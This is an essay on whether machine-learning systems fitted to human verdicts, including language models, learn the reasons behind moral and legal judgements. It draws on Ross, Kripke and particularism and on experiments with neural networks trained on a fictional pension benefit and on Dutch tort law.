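# Whether data-driven systems can capture the reasons behind human judgements

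## Reasons, verdicts and data

A data-driven system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from adjusting numerical parameters to fit examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Organisations use such systems for decisions that seriously affect people. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) lists hiring, loans, medical diagnosis and the handling of repeat offending. The examples are often records of human judgements, such as a recruiter turning down an applicant, a moderator removing a post, or a group of readers calling an act wrong. The people who made these judgements can usually give reasons for them, which they intend as justification. It is a question for both philosophy and machine learning whether a system fitted to these records can capture only the outcomes, or also the reasons and their role in justifying the judgements.

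### A broken promise

A nurse promises a patient who is frightened of his operation that she will sit with him at four o'clock. Just before four, a patient two rooms away pulls out a line and starts to bleed heavily. No other staff are nearby, so the nurse goes to the bleeding patient. By the time she is free, the porters have taken the first patient to theatre, and she has broken her promise.

Most people would call what she did permissible. This is a verdict, the outcome of a judgement without its grounds. A rationale is the set of considerations that someone offers or uses to justify the verdict, here perhaps that heavy bleeding can kill, that nobody else could come, and that the frightened man stood to lose comfort rather than treatment. People can agree on the verdict but disagree about the rationale. A colleague might call the act permissible because he thinks a promise made at work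 never binds anyone, but he would then also have to excuse a nurse who broke the same promise to finish her coffee.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three uses of the word "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acted on. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why the act occurred, though it may not justify it.

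In the nurse's case, one fact can be a reason in all three senses, since the bleeding favoured going, she went because of it, and it explains why she went. But these reasons can easily be different facts. The encyclopedia's example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister might do so to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Likewise, a nurse could do the right thing by running to the bleeding patient, but do it because his family gives generous presents rather than because he is bleeding.

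When someone acts on a mistake, their motivating reason differs from the reason that explains their action. Othello kills Desdemona believing that she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her supposed infidelity cannot favour any action. It still motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Similarly, a nurse leaves her patient because a monitor two rooms away shows a collapsing pulse, when in fact a sensor has slipped off a finger. Some philosophers would add that she had a "subjective" reason, because it is reasonable to act on what a monitor shows.

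All this applies to judgements as well as actions. Suppose a ward manager reviews the incident and judges that the nurse did nothing wrong. The danger to the second patient is a normative reason for that verdict, and it may be the manager's own reason. Or the manager may like the nurse and not notice that this decided the verdict, in which case the liking explains the verdict but doesn't justify it. Philosophers call the relation between a judgement and the reasons it actually rests on *basing*. The encyclopedia entry mostly discusses reasons for action, but it says that an account of what it is for a fact to favour something should arguably cover beliefs and feelings too.

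According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, normative reasons help to settle whether a person must or may do something, and she ought to consider them while deciding. Each reason counts to some degree and can be outweighed. The nurse's promise was a reason to be at one bedside, but it was outweighed by the bleeding, which was a reason to be at another. If a doctor had already reached the bleeding patient, her reason for leaving would have lost most of its force. Philosophers call such a fact a defeater. If she says "I went because he was bleeding", someone can therefore reply that the doctor was already there, and she has to answer that objection or give up the claim that she was justified. In what follows, the justificatory role of a reason means supporting a verdict, being weighed against other reasons, and being open to challenge.

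### Why such judgements depend on values and on context

The nurse's case resembles a well-known earlier example from Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He thought he would plainly be justified in breaking it. Ross considered two simple theories of such cases. The view he ascribes to Kant gives the wrong answer, because it never allows breaking a promise to relieve distress. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce the most good, which supports breaking the promise, but for what Ross took to be the wrong reason. Ross asked what he would do if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would produce exactly equal amounts of good. He would keep the promise without hesitation, which Moore's theory cannot explain.

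Ross concluded that there are several separate grounds of duty, among them promises, past wrongs, services received, the chance to do good and the avoidance of harm. He called these duties *prima facie*, meaning that each would settle the matter if no other were in play. He had no formula for resolving conflicts between them. One studies the situation until one forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which is more pressing. A follower of Moore may object that this leaves us with no principle for deciding. Ross replied that Moore's theory is no better off, because anyone applying it has to compare goods as unlike as knowledge and pleasure and can only form an opinion about which is greater. These judgements depend on values in the sense that several things matter at once, and a judge has to take a view on how much each matters.

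The outweighed consideration still matters, too. Philosophy Now's *When Worlds moral and causal Collide* points out that someone who misses dinner with a friend to fulfil a more stringent duty still owes the friend an explanation and an apology. The nurse owes her first patient the same, but a record that contains only the verdict "permissible" omits that obligation.

The same fact can contribute differently to a judgement from case to case. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) weighs a promise to meet a friend for lunch against different competing claims. Breaking the promise is obviously fine if your mother needs to get to hospital, but much less clearly so if she needs a lift to the food bank where she volunteers. The UAB Reporter (2026) recounts an example from Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in which the circumstances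 change what a lie amounts to. People frown on lying to a spouse, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent judge has to know which differences matter and how much. Some philosophers, known as holists about reasons, hold that a feature can even count for an act in one context and against it in another.

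### Fitting a system to judgements

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts broken promises into "permissible" and "not permissible". Its engineers collect, say, 10,000 short descriptions of incidents like the nurse's. They ask experienced staff for a verdict on each and use the majority answer as its label. Then they set aside 1,000 of the labelled cases until the end.

The program turns each remaining description into a list of numbers and passes them through a mathematical function that outputs the probability that the label is "permissible". The function often has millions of parameters, which start at more or less arbitrary values, so its early outputs are useless. The error, or loss, is commonly measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the true label. If staff labelled the nurse's case "permissible" and the function gave that label a probability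 of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At 0.9 it would be about 0.11, and at 0.1 about 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

The program then adjusts the parameters. For each one, it computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, and it moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each round replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, η is a small step size, and ∇L(θ) collects the slopes of the average loss L(θ) with respect to each parameter. After many thousands of rounds, the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The engineers then run the program on the 1,000 cases they held back. Agreement on these cases matters more than agreement on the training cases, because a function with enough parameters could reproduce the training labels by storing them. "Fit" will mean agreement between outputs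 and examples, in training or in testing.

The formula for the loss includes a description, a label and the parameters, but no term for the reason behind the label. Two settings of the parameters that give the same probabilities get the same loss, whatever in the descriptions produces those probabilities. The fitted program may still be sensitive to reasons. If staff excused broken promises because another patient was in danger, then danger and the label "permissible" will turn up together in the data, and a function that detects danger will predict well. But a function that reached the same predictions another way would get the same loss.

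Kasirzadeh pursues a similar program from the opposite direction, using the example of Nora, a job applicant who asks why a hiring algorithm rejected her. An answer could point to the labelled CVs, the learning procedure, the function it produced, the system's numerical representation of her, or the features of her CV that affected the result. Most technical work on explanation focuses on the function or the features, and might report that short stays in earlier jobs lowered her score. Kasirzadeh objects that such a report shows the pattern at work without showing why anyone should trust the prediction. In the terms used above, it gives Nora an explanatory reason for the output but not a normative reason to reject her.

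### Language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is produced by the same procedure on a far larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, explains that developers first gather a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then "pre-train" a network of connected nodes on it, adjusting the strengths of the connections, known as weights, whenever the network makes mistakes. The usual task for text is to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, so no one has to write labels because the next word serves as the label. The hospital's program in the nurse's case was trained only on verdicts, but internet text also contains people arguing about broken promises, giving advice and explaining themselves, so a language model learns to continue rationales as well.

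A further stage, post-training, prepares the model for use. Developers may train it on chosen examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens the tendencies behind rewarded outputs and weakens those behind penalised ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects what people prefer. For mathematics and computer code, developers can often use an automatic check of correctness instead, but no such check exists for whether the nurse did right. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before the answer, called a "chain of thought". On a moral question, these steps can look very much like deliberation.

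Feedback can also come from a written document. In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a new "constitution" for its models. The earlier version listed standalone principles. The new one explains the reasons for them, because the company holds that a model needs to understand why its developers want a certain behaviour to generalise to new situations. Fortune (2026) describes the method, in which the model criticises and revises its own responses against the principles during training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the document is also used to generate training data and rank responses. The developers thus deliberately included reasons in the training, but this does not establish that they function as reasons in the model's output, and Anthropic cautions that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document.

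### Three questions in one

The question "Can a machine learn moral judgement?" combines at least three others. Can a system predict the verdicts people give? Can it produce good rationales for them? And does it judge on the basis of reasons, so that the considerations relevant to the case cause its verdict?

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on moral competence in language models and criticised it for focusing on predicting verdicts rather than on moral reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) likewise warns that existing evaluations may not adequately assess moral reasoning. Accurate predictions do not show that a system has captured the reasons behind the verdicts. Kilov and colleagues propose testing instead whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say what reasons they supply,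 combine them in a coherent judgement, and recognise when it lacks information. The hospital's program could score 95 per cent on its held-back cases and do none of these things, since it can output only a probability.

Language models can output rationales, and there is fairly strong evidence that these are often good. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had leading models write rubrics listing the considerations that a sound analysis of a case should cover. These rubrics captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in rubrics written by humans. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which people rated models' moral justifications and advice as comparable to those of professional ethicists, or better. The rubric figure again measures agreement with a human record, this time of reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects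 to some other tests of moral reasoning because they too need a human standard of correctness, which does not carry over to settings where people's values differ.

A person can give a good rationale for a verdict that rests on something else, as with the ward manager who likes the nurse and can recite an impeccable argument about bleeding. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) looked for something similar in 13 language models. It sorted their justifications by psychology's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment up to appealing to universal principles. The models' justifications clustered in the top two stages, whereas most human adults reason at the fourth, which is about law and social order. Some models, however, gave these high-stage justifications for choices that belonged to a lower stage, so in those cases the argument was a poor guide to the choice. Even when a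 model's choices matched its arguments, the arguments may not have been the basis for the choices, because training could have linked a type of story with a type of choice and, separately, with a type of argument.

The field's terms for this gap come from *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026). Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs by any route, while moral competence is the ability to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues adapt the distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky, for whom competence was a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance was the use of it on a given occasion (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026). They think competence matters for practical purposes such as predicting how a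 model will behave. May, a co-author, does not believe that current systems have it, but he thinks future ones might.

"Competence" can also be reserved for agents who can be motivated, care about others and bear responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that current language models lack competence in this more demanding sense. Judging on the basis of reasons requires less. The nurse's hypothetical danger-detecting program would not care about anybody, but one could still ask whether it produced its output because of the danger.

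Poor prediction also does not settle whether someone judges on reasons or can state them. A thoughtful nurse who believes that her profession breaks its promises far too lightly would often disagree with the majority label, and so score badly as a predictor, even though she always judges on reasons. Another nurse may act on the right considerations but, when her manager asks for a rationale, be able to say only "I had to go".

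## Right verdicts on the wrong grounds

Suppose that almost every excused broken promise in the hospital's 10,000 reports involved a patient in danger, and that the staff who wrote those reports almost always mentioned blood or alarms. One program could predict "permissible" from the danger, and another from the vocabulary. Both would do equally well on the 1,000 held-back cases, because the same staff wrote those reports in the same way. But the vocabulary program would fail to excuse a nurse who broke a promise because a patient had quietly stopped breathing, and would wrongly excuse one who broke her promise to have coffee with a friend from the blood bank.

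Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. The evidence fits more than one hypothesis, so it cannot settle which is true. The loss used to fit a system has no term for reasons, and more than one rationale will yield any given set of labels. So even perfect agreement with the labels does not show which rationale a system has learned, or whether it has learned one at all. How serious the problem is depends on whether the rival rationales imply different labels for some case that we could check.

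Machine-learning researchers often use the term "shortcut learning" when a model reaches the right answers on the wrong grounds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen, Michaelis et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that staff placed in the picture, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

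A metal token is clearly no reason to diagnose pneumonia. The right grounds for a moral or legal judgement are often harder to identify, which makes it harder to tell whether a system has found them. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a law, generating verdicts from it, and testing how much of the law a network recovers.

### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, did this with a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. ("Open texture" is a term for legal concepts whose boundaries no rule fully fixes.) He chose an invented benefit because in a poorly understood area of real law nobody could check the network's rationale against the right one. A claimant had to meet all six of these conditions:

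1. be of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man;
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
3. be the patient's spouse;
4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have capital of no more than £3,000;
6. live within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if an out-patient.

Bench-Capon generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. He designed equal numbers of the ineligible cases to fail each condition and filled in their other details at random. Each case also had 52 irrelevant details. He trained three small neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers. They classified 98.75 to 99.25 per cent of new cases correctly.

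He then took claimants who met every other condition and varied only their age and sex. The networks with one and two hidden layers awarded the benefit at almost any age, even to small children. The three-layer network, the least accurate of the three, took some account of age, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. All three networks treated the sixth condition, about distance, as always met.

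Bench-Capon worked out how the networks could still score so well. A claimant with random details tends to fail several conditions at once. If each condition fails by chance half the time, a program that checks only four of the six rejects all 800 of the 1,200 ineligible claimants who were designed to fail one of those four. Of the other 400, half happen to fail the first of the four conditions, half of the rest fail the second, and so on, which leaves 25 undetected. The program therefore misses only 25 of 2,400 cases, for an accuracy of about 99 per cent, very close to that of the networks.

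When he tested the networks on cases where each ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition, accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. A program that checked only four of the conditions, but checked them perfectly, would have scored 83 per cent, so the networks had not fully learned even four.

To fix this, Bench-Capon retrained the networks on ineligible cases that each failed only one condition, so that ignoring any condition would lead to errors. The three-layer network never got much above 80 per cent, but the other two now scored about 98 per cent on the harder test. Their age thresholds were still 15 years too low, at 45 for women and 50 for men, but the five-year gap was right. On the original test, the one-layer network scored 99.25 per cent both before retraining, when it ignored age, and afterwards, when it had roughly learned the rule. Bench-Capon concluded that "success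 is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

Because networks from 1993 might be a poor guide to later ones, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, running each version 50 times. They added a training set of 50,000 cases and a separate test for each of the two troublesome conditions, in which the claimant met all the other conditions. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the network with one hidden layer.

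| Training cases | Ordinary test | Ineligible cases fail one condition | Age and sex decide | Patient type and distance decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, may fail several conditions | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400, fail one condition | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000, may fail several conditions | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000, fail one condition | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

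A program that refused everyone would score 57.5 per cent on the age test and 50 per cent on the distance test. The network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases got two verdicts in a thousand wrong on the ordinary test, but barely beat that program on the age test. Training on 2,400 cases of the right sort helped much more than training on twenty times as many ordinary ones.

The networks could represent the two conditions, but the original data gave them little need to learn either one. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant information, networks of the same design learned both, with accuracies of about 98 per cent or higher.

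The choice of learning method also affects which part of a rationale a system misses. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe other methods tried on the same benefit. A program called HeRo, which produces readable rules instead of a network, found rules that were highly accurate but left out the contributions condition entirely. Another method produced nearly perfect rules after an expert had explained six of its mistakes, which suggests that systems can learn something from recorded reasons that they do not learn from further verdicts.

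### Looking inside the network

Bench-Capon looked for the rationale in the network itself rather than in its verdicts. He ran the network in reverse, from a verdict back to the claimant's details, to see which details mattered. This picked out most of the relevant ones but missed patient type and distance, which matter only in combination. Living 70 miles away counts against the wife of an in-patient and in favour of the wife of an out-patient, so on average it appears to make no difference.

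In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried SHAP and LIME, two widely used tools that estimate how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP exposed the problem in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, since sex and patient type were not among the 20 most influential inputs. But for the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP gave patient type and distance high scores, although that network got only 64 per cent of the distance cases right. The network was using the relevant facts in the wrong way, which a list of influential inputs could not reveal because it does not show how each input was used.

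### The duty to repair damage

Steging and colleagues next turned to a real piece of law. Under articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, someone who commits an unlawful act must repair the damage it causes, if the act can be imputed to them. In a simplified form, whether this duty exists depends on ten yes-or-no facts:

duty ⇔ damage ∧ causation ∧ (fault ∨ law ∨ opinion) ∧ (unwritten ∨ ((statute ∨ right) ∧ ¬justified)) ∧ ¬(statute ∧ ¬purpose)

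Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The first bracket is imputability: the act was the person's fault, or they are answerable for its cause by law or by common opinion. The second is unlawfulness: the act broke an unwritten norm of proper conduct, or it broke a statute or violated a right without justification. The last bracket rules out cases where the person broke a statute whose purpose was not to prevent this sort of damage. (The published formula attaches the names "unlawfulness" and "imputability" to each other's conditions. The wording of the code, which Steging and colleagues reproduce, and the sizes of the test sets both support the names used here.)

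Ten yes-or-no facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and the duty exists in 112 of them. Steging and colleagues trained networks on 500 examples, half of which had the answer "yes". Together they covered about 35 per cent of the possible cases. The networks scored 98 to 99 per cent on a general test with the same balance of answers, and about 97 to 98 per cent on the full set of 1,024.

The test for imputability used the 128 cases that met every other condition. The networks scored 91 to 94 per cent, not far above the 87.5 per cent that a program would score by always answering "yes", which is the correct answer in 112 of the cases.

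The general test depends very little on imputability, as the formula shows. Without that condition, the formula gives the wrong answer in only 16 of the 1,024 cases, those in which everything else holds but nobody is answerable. Half the cases in the general test are "no" cases, so the omission lowers the score by 0.5 × 16/912, or about 0.9 percentage points. A program that ignored only imputability would therefore score 99.1 per cent, slightly more than any of the three networks. Such cases are just as rare in training. The coverage that Steging and colleagues report fits a training set with all 112 "yes" cases and 250 of the 912 "no" cases, and on average only four or five of those 250 would fail on imputability alone.

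The published figures conflict on how badly the networks did on the 16 "no" cases. The three-layer network's accuracy of 91.45 per cent means about 11 errors in 128 cases. The paper reports that it made no errors on the "yes" cases, so it must have got about 11 of the 16 "no" cases wrong, or 68 per cent. But Steging and colleagues put the error rate on those cases at 87.5 per cent, which would mean 14 errors and an accuracy of 89 per cent.

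They took that figure from the network's average output on the "no" cases, which they give as 0.875, where 1 means "yes". A correct "no" may still have an output of, say, 0.4, so the average can be higher than the share of wrong answers, but not by enough to explain the gap. Even if every wrong answer had an output of 1 and every right one was just under the cut-off of 0.5, the average would be only about 0.84.

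The figures for unlawfulness differ in the opposite direction. The accuracy implies about 12 errors in 56 "no" cases, or 21 per cent, whereas the average output suggests 1.8 per cent. The longer version of the paper repeats both pairs of figures without explanation.

Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability". If the accuracies are right, this is fair for the networks with one and three hidden layers, which each got about 11 of the 16 cases wrong, but too strong for the network with two, which got about seven wrong.

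### What targeted tests can and cannot settle

These experiments suggest a practical response when finite data fit more than one rationale. If two rationales disagree about a possible case, one can construct that case and see what the system does. Steging and colleagues recommend first checking ordinary accuracy, then writing test cases for each element of the rationale, and finally using the results to redesign the training data.

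The method also works on a more complicated law. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied it to the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had analysed the article into five issues that depend on 32 factual questions, and the researchers generated artificial cases from this analysis. They scored the networks from 0 (no better than chance) to 100 (perfect). A network trained on 5,000 ordinary cases scored 99.5 overall, but 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complicated issues. After training on cases where at most one issue failed, those two scores rose to 98.3 and 99.1, and the overall score rose slightly.

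More ordinary data also improved the rationale here, so fit and rationale can improve together. The advantage of the tailored cases shrank as the training sets grew, but data are usually scarce in law. The tailored cases also helped when the researchers deliberately corrupted a moderate share of the facts, though the advantage disappeared at around 40 per cent.

A critic could object that the procedure is circular, because writing the test for age requires already knowing that age matters, and someone who knows the law has little reason to train a network on it. Bench-Capon made a similar point about his own results, saying that without prior knowledge of the benefit, nobody could have told that the conditions the networks had found were incomplete. Someone who has only the verdicts also can't tell whether the rejected claims tend to fail one condition or several. Bench-Capon thought that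 real claims might mostly be near misses, because people with no chance of qualifying rarely apply, but this too assumes that claimants know something about the rules.

I think this objection limits the method without defeating it, because engineers can test part of a rationale without knowing all of it. The hospital's engineers may have no general theory of promises, but they can be confident that a friend's job at the blood bank doesn't excuse anything, and they can write 50 cases to check whether the system treats it as an excuse. Researchers use the same approach on language models. However, a targeted test cannot rule out a mistaken rationale that nobody has thought of.

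Each law in these experiments was also a list of explicit conditions, which the researchers had used to generate the verdicts. Human judgements about promises may not follow any such list, in which case there would be no complete set of conditions to test.

### When every case is in the data

The Dutch tort law domain has only 1,024 possible cases, so a training set can include them all and leave no unseen case on which rival rationales would lead to different verdicts. Steging and colleagues also trained networks on 5,000 examples that covered every possible case. The networks with one and two hidden layers made no mistakes on any test, including those for imputability and unlawfulness. Steging and colleagues remark that anyone who has all the cases could use a lookup table instead.

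A table of every possible case would have 1,024 rows, each with ten yes-or-no facts and an answer. It would score 100 per cent on every test, including those designed to examine the rationale. If fault is the only ground for holding someone answerable, changing "fault" from yes to no leads to a row with a different answer, as the law requires. If having a rationale only meant giving the right answer whenever the relevant facts change, the table would have the rationale of Dutch tort law.

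That seems too generous. Suppose parliament abolished the defence of justification. A lawyer who understood the law would strike out one exception, but 28 answers in the table would have to change, and nothing in the table marks which ones. If parliament instead added an exception for injured people who had consented to the risk, the lawyer would need one more clause, but the table would need another 1,024 rows. A single consideration in the lawyer's reasoning supports or defeats a verdict across many cases. The table stores each case separately, so justification plays no common role in it, even though every answer agrees with the law on justification.

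The fitted networks are harder to classify. The one-layer network has 145 adjustable parameters, far fewer than the table has rows, so it probably uses regularities in the law instead of storing each case. These may not be the regularities a lawyer would cite. HeRo's rules granted the pensioners' benefit by default and listed grounds for refusing it, whereas Bench-Capon's listed the conditions a claimant must satisfy. If we repaired HeRo's rules to cover all six conditions, the two versions would agree about every claimant whose details were complete. But if a claimant's bank statement were missing, an office that required proof of each condition would refuse her, while one that required proof of a ground for refusal would pay her. No record of verdicts on complete files would reveal this difference in who has to prove what.

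The difficulty may not be special to machines, according to a more radical argument in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition and that she ought to answer 125.

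If she replies that she learned a method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Pointing out that addition is simpler doesn't help either. Simplicity is a good guide when we are unsure what the fact is, but Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact to discover.

Many philosophers have answered that she meant addition because she was disposed to say 125, even before anyone asked. This is the most natural reply for anyone thinking about fitted systems, since a network's parameters determine what it would output for inputs it has never received. Kripke objected that our dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too large for anyone to add in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, the theory seems to imply that she means some odd function and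 computes it perfectly. Above all, the question was what she should say, and her dispositions determine only what she will say. Defenders of the reply appeal to what she would say under ideal conditions, but those conditions are hard to describe without assuming that she means addition.

David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argued that some functions and properties are objectively more natural than others, and that this helps to determine what people mean. On this view, people would mean addition rather than quus because addition is the more natural function. Paul Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, defended the view that facts about meaning are real but cannot be reduced to facts of another kind, so the sceptic was wrong to demand a reduction. Kripke suggested, from his reading of Wittgenstein, that no fact about an individual in isolation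 determines what she means. We say that someone means addition when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't.

If Kripke's sceptic is right, no fact about the network alone or a Dutch judge alone makes either follow the Dutch rule on imputability. His argument therefore gives us no reason to deny rationales to machines in particular. Bench-Capon found much more ordinary failures. His networks gave pensions to children, which he could show with a few dozen test cases. They were not following a bizarre variant of the age condition that differed from it only in some remote case.

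Kripke's discussion does help clarify what counts as a mistake. He noted that a machine can break down, but that we cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it has, because this depends on what its designer intended. Similarly, when the fitted networks award the benefit to a ten-year-old, this is an error only relative to the benefit's rules, because the award is exactly what the trained parameters produce.

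### Values behind behaviour

The reasons for a judgement usually include values, such as how much a promise matters compared with a life. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer these values by searching for the goals that would best explain someone's behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's values, even if we know what the person would do in every possible situation.

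Their argument separates what a person wants from how well she pursues it. A reward function R assigns a value to each outcome. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. If R correctly describes what she values and p correctly describes how she chooses, then p(R) = π.

Now define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite: (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give this planner the opposite values and the two reversals cancel:

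(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

One explanation of the nurse's behaviour is that she wants patients to live and chooses sensibly. Another is that she wants them to bleed to death and reliably chooses whatever serves that aim worst. Both explanations predict that she runs to the bleeding patient, and they predict the same behaviour in every other situation. So no observation of her behaviour, even in a carefully designed test case, can show which is correct.

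Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function. By this measure, the second explanation is at most very slightly more complicated than the first, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few instructions, however long the original program is.

Simplicity may even favour a wrong answer. Take a planner that always picks the act with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else. This pair explains her behaviour perfectly and portrays her as incapable of error. Describing it takes little more than describing her policy. Any correct pair must be at least about as long, because one can obtain the policy by running the planner on the reward function. In symbols, if K is the length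 of the shortest description and c is a constant that does not depend on the person,

K(trivial pair) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

for every pair (p, R) that produces π, provided c is large enough to cover both steps. A realistic account of the nurse would include her values as well as her habits, biases and lapses of attention, and would probably be longer than the trivial one.

The constants are somewhat open to dispute because they depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which reversed planners took a million instructions to write, but this would build in the assumption that people broadly pursue what they value.

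Armstrong and Mindermann think we need some assumption of this kind. A common one is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often. In one standard version, the probability of an act is proportional to exp(βR), where R is its value to the person and β, which must be positive, measures how reliably she chooses. If the nurse goes to the bleeding patient 95 per cent of the time and stays with the frightened one otherwise, β times the difference in value is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Since β is positive, she must value going more. The assumption excludes the reversed explanation, which would require a negative β.

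This assumption is modest, and we make it about each other all the time. But it doesn't let us identify systematic mistakes. Suppose an exhausted nurse always goes to whichever patient is shouting. On the noisily rational account, she values answering shouts. If she later says that she should have gone to the quiet patient, we would normally conclude that she values something else and had chosen badly. But her remark is also behaviour, and it is evidence about her values only if we assume that such regrets reveal them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and argue that we cannot get them from observation alone.

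The same difficulty affects the hospital's labels. Suppose night-shift staff excuse more broken promises than day-shift staff. They may think promises matter less at night, when most patients are asleep, or they may be too tired to consider the patient who was left waiting. If the first explanation is right, their leniency reflects a reason the engineers would want the program to learn, but if the second is right, it is an error the engineers would want to correct. A program fitted to the labels would reproduce the leniency either way.

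## Whether context-dependent judgement can be learned without rules

Nobody has a complete list of conditions for judging broken promises, as there is for the pensioners' benefit. Some philosophers think nobody could write one, because good moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that no finite set of general principles settles every case. If they are right, it is unclear what a system could learn from past verdicts that would apply to new cases. Yet people routinely judge new cases, and they learned to do so at least partly from examples.

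### Judgement without a code

Aristotle held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) recounts. John McDowell developed this idea in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that however carefully a thoughtful person writes down everything she believes about how to treat others, cases will turn up in which applying this code mechanically strikes her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because no formula could capture her outlook in the first place. On this view, a good nurse who leaves one patient for another knows that she should "by being a certain kind of person", one who sees such situations in a distinctive way, rather than by deducing it from a principle.

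McDowell answered the objection that, without a rule, a person's ethical judgements would be mere whims. He used the remarks of Wittgenstein's from which Kripke drew his puzzle about addition. If even arithmetic relies in the end on a shared sense of how to go on, we should not demand a formula that guarantees agreement in ethics. But if this argument works, it applies to every concept. The moral law would then be no less secure than a rule of logic, and followers of Kant would hardly object to that.

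McDowell's picture of moral perception is also compatible with hidden rules. The encyclopedia entry compares it with grammar, which may well follow rules even though a fluent speaker just "sees" that a sentence is wrong and often can't say why. The failure of every code so far also doesn't prove that all codes must fail. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser nevertheless relied on the claim that moral judgement can't be codified in an argument against autonomous weapons.

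### How context changes a reason

Jonathan Dancy, the main defender of moral particularism (the view that moral thought does not depend on principles), argued from holism about reasons. Levine relays one of Dancy's examples in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*. Having borrowed something from a man is usually a reason to return it to him, but if you then learn that he stole it, you should not.

Holists distinguish the fact that favours an act from the surrounding facts that affect whether, and how strongly, it does so. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the humour of a remark is a reason to make it. A receptive audience is an enabler, a background condition that allows the humour to count. If the remark is also offensive, this may be a defeater, leaving the humour with no force. If the mood in the room is unduly sombre, the humour may count for more than usual.

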